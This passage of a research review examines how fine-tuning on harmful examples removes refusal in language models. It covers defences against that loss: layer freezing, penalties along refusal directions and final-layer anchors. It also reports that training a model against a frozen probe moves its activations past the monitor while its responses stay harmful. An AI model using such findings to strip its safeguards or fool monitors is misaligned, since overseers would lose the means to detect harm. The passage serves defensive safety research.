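The models lost about a third or more of their reasoning accuracy, but their responses stayed safe. Probes for harmful questions also stayed close to 100% accurate at every layer, as one would expect if almost every head carries information about whether a question is harmful.

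The experiment is weaker evidence that the probes found the heads responsible for reasoning. In the first 11 layers, the reasoning probes' accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, so their ranking may have been mostly noise. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the selection mattered. A safe response is also not necessarily a refusal, because nonsense from a damaged model is safe too. Lee and colleagues compared Llama Guard's ratings with a separate test for explicit refusals on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. The results differed for 9,653 responses, and in 92% of those cases Llama Guard rated the response safe although it contained no recognisable refusal.

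### Copying the original activations back

Li and colleagues argued that LoRA had changed the features that cause refusals, but they did not check whether restoring the original activations brings refusals back. Lee and colleagues ran this test on six aligned models that had lost refusal, although they had fine-tuned them on harmful rather than benign data. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same tokens and replaced the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream after one layer with the original's, first for the prompt and then for each new response token. They repeated this for a series of layers.

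Replacing the residual stream after an early layer did little, but at a certain depth refusal came back abruptly. Lee and colleagues define this transition depth as the first tested layer where replacement brings refusal to half the rate achieved at the last layer. It was about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more than four-fifths of the way through Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. When they inserted the original model's activations on a harmless prompt instead, refusal stayed close to its level in the damaged model, so overwriting alone did not cause the refusals.

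This supports part of the explanation by Li and colleagues, since something in the lower layers' activations had changed and restoring it brought back refusal. But the replacement covered the whole residual stream, which contains much more than the safety features. Writing only the original refusal direction back into Llama's damaged layers recovered little refusal. A one-dimensional summary of the full replacement also recovered little in Llama and Yi, though it could match the full replacement in OLMo-2-13B. A linear probe also uses a single direction, and frozen probes still ranked most harmful prompts above benign ones in the same damaged models. In Llama at least, the missing part was probably something other than the distinction a probe detects.

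### Why locating a behaviour does not show where to protect it

Freezing every layer up to the transition depth during fine-tuning preserved no more refusal than leaving all the layers trainable, even though those layers produce the original activations that restore refusal. Lee and colleagues froze these layers (18 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and repeated the fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Llama then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and the other five models refused at most 3%.

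Replacing the whole residual stream at the transition depth amounts to joining the original model's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper layers.

| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | Intact |
| Fine-tuned | Changed | Changed together with the lower layers | Lost |
| Fine-tuned, with activations replaced | Original | Changed together with the lower layers | Largely restored |
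| Fine-tuned with lower layers frozen | Original | Changed on their own | Lost |

The last two models have the same lower layers and differ only in how training changed the upper ones. In the ordinary run, the changes to the upper layers were not enough to abolish refusal on their own, because the lower layers had changed too. With the lower layers frozen, training on the same objective could change only the upper layers, and it changed them differently. When Lee and colleagues repeated the replacement test on the partly frozen models, the transition had moved to a later layer. Replacing activations shows where one finished training run damaged refusal, but a defence has to work against future runs, which can damage refusal in other layers.

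Wei and colleagues had found a similar result with individual weights. They froze the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary Alpaca instructions. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 23% of harmful requests after 10 examples, compared with 53% without freezing. After 100 examples, the figures were 89% and 94%. Keeping these weights fixed therefore does not guarantee refusal, even though removing them destroys it.

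Both studies found some protection when the training signal was weak. Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When 5% of the examples were harmful, freezing Llama's lower layers kept refusal between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned its task. At 15%, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. When the harmful share was low, freezing the layers up to the transition depth preserved more refusal on average than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, in all four models they compared. The method could therefore help a company whose customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in the data they upload.

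Freezing also had a smaller effect that the near-zero refusal rate does not capture. Across the six models trained only on harmful examples, the share of responses that contained no refusal but were still rated safe by Llama Guard rose from 7% to 30% with freezing. About two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning, so the partly frozen models' responses still showed some caution.

### Penalising movement along refusal directions

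Another approach leaves the layers free to change but discourages movement in the directions that matter for refusal. The researchers behind *RefusalGuard* first find k such directions in the original model's residual stream and store them as the columns of a matrix B, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. For an activation h on a harmful prompt, Bᵀh gives the k coordinates along these directions. They then follow three quantities during fine-tuning:

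- alignment = ‖Bᵀh‖ / ‖h‖
- subspace drift = 1 − ‖BᵀB′‖* / k
- interference = ‖BBᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖

Alignment is the length of the activation's refusal part, ‖Bᵀh‖, divided by the activation's total length. They call a decline in alignment directional drift, but alignment can fall even when the refusal part stays the same. If B is the single direction (1, 0) and h changes from (3, 4) to (3, 6), alignment drops from 0.60 to 0.45 although the refusal coordinate is still 3. It therefore helps that they also report ‖Bᵀh‖ by itself.

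Subspace drift compares B with B′, the refusal directions that the same procedure finds in the fine-tuned model. The starred norm is the sum of the singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Drift is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. With one direction, drift equals 1 − |cos θ|. The safety direction in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* rotated by 54.4° on average, and a rotation of that size would give a drift of 0.42.

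Interference estimates how much of the change Δh from a training step falls inside the refusal subspace. It needs a baseline because a random change in d dimensions also has a component in a k-dimensional subspace, typically about √(k/d) of its length. With k = 4 and d = 4,096, that is about 0.03.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lower alignment and smaller refusal coordinates, while drift, interference and the success rate of harmful requests had grown. These parallel trends are weak evidence that the changes in representation cause the loss of refusal, since almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with that loss. A better test is to hold the representation in place and measure whether the model still loses refusal.

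The method keeps the model's weights frozen and trains small low-rank edits, which the model adds to its hidden states as it runs. With δ for such an edit, the training loss is:

L = L(task) + λ · average of ‖BBᵀδ‖²

The penalty is zero for an edit perpendicular to the refusal directions and grows with the size of an edit along them. As with SaLoRA's projection, an unpenalized edit at one layer can still move activations along the next layer's refusal directions.

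The researchers compared this method with LoRA after training on the same ten harmful examples. The ranges in the table cover three safety benchmarks:

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | Gemma-2-9B, penalty | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 67.5–74.0% | 1.3–3.0% | 69.0–75.0% | 0.9–2.0% |
| Responses with a top rating for harmfulness | 65.5–69.0% | 22.6–35.5% | 65.5–69.0% | 21.0–33.0% |
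| Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems | 70.5% | 60.4% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

The penalty itself seems to matter. Training the same kind of edit without the penalty also weakened the refusal directions and made harmful requests succeed more often, so frozen weights alone do not explain the protection.

However, the first two rows are hard to reconcile. With LoRA, the share of top harmfulness ratings is close to the success rate, as it should be. With the penalty, at most 3% of requests succeeded and at least 97% of responses counted as refusals, yet between a fifth and a third of responses received a top harmfulness rating. One of the two measures must be unreliable for these models. The penalty clearly reduced harmful answers by either measure, but the true reduction may be much smaller than the drop in success rates.

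### Whether safety has directions of its own

The penalty assumes that refusal occupies directions that other abilities do not need. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), who built software for comparing such methods, call this account contested in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They cite research finding that the weight updates for safety and for general capability are not linearly separable, which agrees with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. The loss of nine to ten points on GSM8K relative to LoRA fits this, since constraining shared directions would also restrict ordinary learning. However, the two methods also differ in other ways.

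The removal experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the overlap between weights that matter for safety and weights that matter for ordinary tasks is large but incomplete. The weights with the highest safety scores were also essential for ordinary tasks, but a small remainder affected safety much more than other abilities. They measured less overlap in MLP layers than in attention layers. A projection or penalty might therefore protect refusal with a tolerable loss of other abilities even if it doesn't isolate a pure safety subspace, so its success would be poor evidence that such a subspace exists.

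### The size of the movement and a constraint at the last layer

Some defences limit how far activations move without choosing specific directions. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this keeps a model safe by training one on harmful examples under a strict limit on the distance between its activations and the original ones. Between steps 120 and 480, this distance stayed at about 35, while the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%. When the limit was on the distance between the weights, that distance went from 0.90 to 0.88 between steps 60 and 600, while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%.

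Ordinary training on a benign task moved the activations further than this harmful training did, but only the harmful run was subject to a limit, so the comparison does not show that harmful training naturally moves activations less. The harmful run itself gives better evidence that distance alone cannot indicate how safe a model is, because its behaviour got much worse while its activations stayed equally far from the original ones.

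Lu and colleagues proposed a constraint in one particular place, the residual stream after the last layer. Before fine-tuning, they record this vector at the last token of a few harmful prompts, called anchors. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the loss:

L = L(task) + λ · average over anchors of ‖h − h(original)‖²

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Without a defence, an average of 70.7% of responses to harmful prompts were harmful. With eight anchors, the average was 5.7%, compared with 25.1% for the best of four other defences. Average performance on the ordinary tasks was as good as without any defence. When they raised the harmful share of the data to 30% for one task, harmful responses stayed below 10%.

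The effect of the penalty depended strongly on the layer. With the same penalty, 76.8% of responses were harmful when it was applied at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. This agrees with the freezing experiments, in which the layers above the protected ones could undo refusal by themselves, because layer 32 has no layers above it.

The success at layer 32 can be explained simply, without recognition of harm. The model's scores for the next token depend only on this final vector, so keeping it unchanged at the end of a prompt also preserves the probabilities for the first token of the response. The penalty therefore comes close to directly training the model to start its answer as the original model would, much like SafeHold's target for the first response token. It has no direct effect on later tokens, because no later position attends to the last layer's output.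 Those tokens stay safe only if the protection spreads through the weights that all tokens share.

A single anchor reduced harmful responses from 67.8% to about 6% on one task. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a shared representation of refusal. In the original model, the final vectors for new harmful prompts were an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. Such clustering is expected at this position if the model begins most of its refusals with the same few words. The experiment shows that constraining the final vectors can preserve refusal. A model trained this way might still refuse harmful requests even if its middle layers represent them quite differently than the original model's do.

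### Training a model to satisfy a probe

If a probe's direction controlled behaviour, pushing activations to the harmless side of its boundary should make responses harmless. The researchers in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that answer harmful requests. One was a Llama 3 8B Instruct model without its refusal direction, and the other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer never gave it such safeguards. They trained a probe on harmful and harmless responses, let the model write responses of its own, and used the probe's scores on these as the loss. With z = w·h + b for a token's score, where positive means harmful, the loss is:

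L = average over response tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · L(KL)

A token with a score of 2 contributes 3, one with a score of −0.5 contributes 0.5, and one at or below −1 contributes nothing. The second term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to the original ones. No example shows the model how to respond to a harmful request.

With a frozen probe, the probe term of the loss fell to zero, so the probe classified nearly all response tokens as harmless by a clear margin. The responses remained harmful, averaging above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. New probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations. Training had moved the activations across the old probe's boundary with little change in behaviour. This matters for interpreting the result of Li and colleagues, because a frozen probe can fail completely even when the model's behaviour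 hasn't changed.

By contrast, harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers kept updating the probe. After each change to the model, they trained the probe a little further on the new activations for the same labelled responses, so that its boundary followed the representation. The model versions they selected kept at least 95% of the original performance on general tasks.

However, at most 1% of the models' responses were explicit refusals. The models instead steered the request towards something harmless, gave an answer without usable content, or wrote garbled text, which was especially common in Mistral. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that the word can describe a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A model can therefore get a low harmfulness score by misreading a request or writing garbled text, as well as by refusing.

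Another intervention confirms that the improvement did not depend on refusal. Removing the refusal direction raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07.

The method worked more cleanly for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonest responses, then tested whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer. Its responses stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises more often.

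Training against a detector could teach a model to hide what the detector measures. To check for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. "Polytope" refers to a set of 16 non-linear probes, all of which a response must satisfy.

| Model and property | AUC before training | After training with one linear probe | After training with the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
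| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Probes could still detect both harmfulness and dishonesty after training. The values come from the best layer in each model, which may not be one that the loss acted on. The test responses came from labelled datasets, so the probes measured whether a model's representations still distinguish harmful or dishonest text in its input. Part of the difference is in the wording of the responses, which training cannot change. Monitoring requires detecting harm or dishonesty in the trained model's own output, which is a harder test.
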